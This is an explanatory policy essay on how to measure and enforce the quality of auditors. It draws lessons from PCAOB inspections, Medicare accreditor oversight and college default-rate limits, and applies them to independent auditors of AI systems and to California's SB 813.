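CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that leniency is a real possibility. The combined deficiency rate for the four largest firms fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a year, though the earlier trend pointed to between 14 and 17 percent. The post calculates the odds of so large a fall by chance alone at about 1 in 14,000. It suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the law keeps those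 exchanges secret. The four firms' reports all had the same date the year before, but this time the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last.

The post admits that this is speculation, and there are innocent explanations. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence, improved too, though inspectors looked at fewer than 30 audits from each. The four largest firms had also done nearly as well before, with a combined deficiency rate of 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). In October 2026 the board's staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But a report by the board's own staff can't settle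 whether the board was lenient. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would show whether findings disappeared, and the post suggests that Congress or the audited companies ask for the drafts.

The suspicion arose partly because the board had recently lost much of its independence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the board's members and approves its budget, replaced all but one of them. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. The blog post offers no evidence that he influenced EY's report. The board's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and the board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the board has approved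 $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's approval. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported in August that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

The board may also change what it inspects. PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) proposed focusing inspections on each firm's system for controlling quality, with reviews of individual audits as a supplement. Inspecting these systems makes sense because a single fault in one can spoil hundreds of audits. But like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a sound system is only indirect evidence of good work, and the board has put its criticisms of these systems in a nonpublic part of its reports. If the final plan, approved in November, keeps this emphasis, outsiders could find it harder to tell whether audits are improving.

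### Inspecting hospitals a second time

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, relies on private accreditors to confirm that many hospitals, hospices and clinics meet its safety rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, oversees these accreditors, which are responsible for more than 9,000 facilities (CMS, 2026). To check the accreditors' work, state inspectors revisit some of the facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit.

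The agency summarises the results as a disparity rate, the share of revisited facilities where the accreditor missed a serious problem that was probably already there. CustomsMobile reproduces the regulation's own example. State inspectors revisit 200 facilities and find serious problems at 60 of them, while the accreditor had reported comparable problems at only 22 of those 60:

(60 − 22) / 200 = 19 percent

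This accreditor missed serious problems at 38 of the 60 facilities that had them, or 63 percent. Dividing the 38 misses by all 200 visits gives a rate of only 19 percent, which makes the accreditor look fairly reliable, because most of the facilities had no serious problems to find. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) warned that the measure then in use for hospitals could mask problems with an accreditor's performance.

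Even so, the official rates were high. Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* reports a rate of 46 percent in fiscal year 2016, up from 38 and 39 percent earlier. Plunkett's later article, *2020 Report to Congress*, lists the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights as the areas where accreditors kept missing problems.

PSQH's *CMS Restarting Pilot Project Putting Agency Surveyors Side-by-Side with AO Teams* reports the accreditors' objection that some of these problems might not have existed when their own teams visited. The objection is fair for a fire exit blocked last week, but weak for a wall built without fire protection. To get around it, the agency began a pilot in 2018 in which observers accompanied the accreditor's team and scored its work. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) records 30 such observations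 in the 2019 fiscal year, a pause that August and a restart in 2024. Observation removes the dispute about timing, but a team that knows it is being scored will probably be more careful than usual, so a surprise second visit is a better test of its ordinary work.

The hospital programme also had interruptions and delays. GAO found in 2004 that the agency had cut the number of second visits. The agency suspended them in the 2021 fiscal year because of the pandemic. Its report to Congress on that year is dated August 2025, so an accreditor could do poor work for years before the public saw the figures.

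Measuring these failures also did not stop the rate from rising, perhaps because an accreditor lost too little when state inspectors contradicted it. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, could earn a bonus for accuracy. The agency's June 2026 rule, which takes effect in June 2027, creates a new process for monitoring accreditors' performance. It also bars them from selling rehearsal inspections to facilities they accredit, either before a first inspection or in the 12 months before a renewal. The original proposal, summarised in CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), would also have made accreditors with worrying results submit a public plan of correction.

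### Cutting off colleges by their default rates

Under the default limits of 1990, a college lost access to the federal loan programmes if too many of its borrowers defaulted for three years in a row, regardless of its accreditor's opinion. The limits removed 607 accredited schools from the programmes.

Stephanie Cellini, Rajeev Darolia and Lesley Turner studied the effects on students when for-profit colleges lost aid in this way. Enrolment at those colleges fell sharply, but growth at local community colleges, where students were less likely to default, offset 60 to 70 percent of the loss. Other for-profit colleges nearby also lost students, possibly because the penalties damaged their reputation. Cutting off aid to a bad college therefore did less harm than the college's defenders might have predicted, largely because students had a cheap public alternative.

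Colleges then learned to lower their official default rates. The rate counts only borrowers who default within a set period after repayment begins, now three years. Borrowers in forbearance can temporarily stop paying without defaulting, although interest usually keeps adding to their debt. Someone who spends 30 months in forbearance and then never pays can't default within the three years, because default takes at least nine months of missed payments. GAO reported in 2018 that some consultants hired by colleges had steered borrowers towards forbearance even when other options would have suited them better.

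A fixed limit also works slowly, because three consecutive groups of borrowers must each have time to default, and it is harder on colleges with low-income students. But an accreditor can't argue with it. Congress could have used the same figures to judge the accreditors, by counting how many of each accreditor's colleges crossed the limit and adjusting for students' incomes.

### What could count as a result for AI auditors

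AI auditing has no equivalent of the default rate. The obvious candidate is a count of serious flaws discovered after an auditor has approved a system. A flaw should count against the auditor only if it was present during the audit, it fell within the audit's scope, and a competent team could have found it.

Hospital accreditors could plausibly say that a problem arose after they left. AI auditors will say the same, and Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A hospital can't preserve a ward as it was when inspected, but a developer can store an exact copy of the approved model and its settings, which a second team could test a year later. This would work for checking a model's behaviour, but not staff conduct or office security.

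Incident reports are a rougher measure, because they depend on how many people use a system and how honest its developer is. If one model has 100 million users and 50 reported incidents, and another has 1 million users and 5, the second has ten times as many reported incidents per user. The auditor of a developer that reports every failure would look worse than the auditor of one that hides them. Incident reports are therefore more useful for choosing which audits to re-examine than for ranking auditors.

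Planting defects would be a faster way to test auditors. With a developer's help, a public body could switch off a safeguard in a test copy of a model, or remove an approval from a set of records, and see whether the auditor noticed. Some of the copies would have to be sound, because otherwise an auditor that reported a defect every time would get a perfect score. The developer would also have to keep the planted defects secret, and it might tip off an auditor it liked. These tests can measure only how well an auditor finds kinds of defects that somebody has already thought of.

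A public body could check auditors most directly by repeating a sample of their tests, as second teams did in Gujarat and in hospitals. The two teams might still share blind spots, especially if they used the same tools. But repeating tests produces far more information than waiting for a disaster, as a hypothetical comparison shows.

Suppose that models approved by a strict auditor each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and models approved by a lenient auditor each have a 3 percent chance. Each auditor has five approved models in use for ten years. If the risks are independent, the strict auditor has about a 39 percent chance of at least one disaster in that time (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 50), while the lenient auditor has about a 22 percent chance of none (0.97 to the power of 50).

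Now suppose that a public body repeats 50 tests from each auditor's work. The strict auditor missed a serious flaw in 10 percent of its tests and the lenient one in 30 percent. If the public body investigates any auditor with ten or more misses, it will wrongly suspect the strict auditor about 2 percent of the time and overlook the lenient one about 4 percent of the time. It could have these results within months. The comparison holds only if an auditor that misses ordinary flaws will also miss the ones that lead to catastrophe. That is plausible, but nobody can verify it until catastrophes have happened.

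### Penalties for auditors and cover for their clients

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could hold auditors to account by revoking their accreditation or by "other means". They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results.

The PCAOB is a good model for inspecting files, since there is fairly strong evidence that its inspections improved audits, but it is a less reassuring model of independence. The proposed body is meant to gain legitimacy from the government's approval of its standards, but the SEC's power over the PCAOB let a new administration replace most of the board and cut its budget. Long, staggered terms would not be enough to prevent this, because the PCAOB's members already had staggered terms. An AI version would need funding that officials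 can't easily cut and a rule against dismissing its members without good cause.

California's SB 813 gives the job to a state agency. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the agency's procedures for suspending or ending an independent verification organization's designation must consider six grounds:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
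- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

These grounds cover most of what went wrong at ACICS, but the law does little to help the agency find out when one applies. It doesn't require the agency to inspect audits or repeat tests. Each organisation must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to the information in its application, but not on flaws that came to light after its audits. If somebody kept track of those flaws, a poor record could count as evidence of incompetence. The agency could fill this gap when it writes its criteria and procedures.

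Neither plan sets out a scale of penalties, and an overseer whose only penalties are severe will hesitate to use them, especially when few auditors exist. SB 813 mentions only suspension and termination. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues allows for lighter penalties with the phrase "or other means" but doesn't name any. Their plan for accrediting auditors includes tiers and specialties, which would make a natural scale. An auditor that did poor work on cybersecurity, for example, could lose that specialty and keep the rest. The overseer could also bar an auditor from taking new clients, as the Department of Education could have done with ACICS in 2011, or require a second firm to check its reports.

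SB 813 also has no provision for clients whose auditor is suspended, and the auditor-of-auditors recommendation doesn't mention them. This omission would be much more serious under a law that required audits by licensed firms, as the federal discussion draft would, than it is in California, where no developer has to hire one of these organisations. If three firms each audited two of six developers and one firm lost its licence, two developers would need a new auditor, and the remaining firms would have to audit three developers each. The regulator might then tolerate a bad auditor to avoid leaving two developers unable to comply.

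Hospitals have a better arrangement, because state inspectors can examine them directly for Medicare, so they don't depend on their accreditor staying open. A public team that could take over a few AI audits at short notice would serve the same purpose, and it could repeat other auditors' tests when it had no audits to take over.
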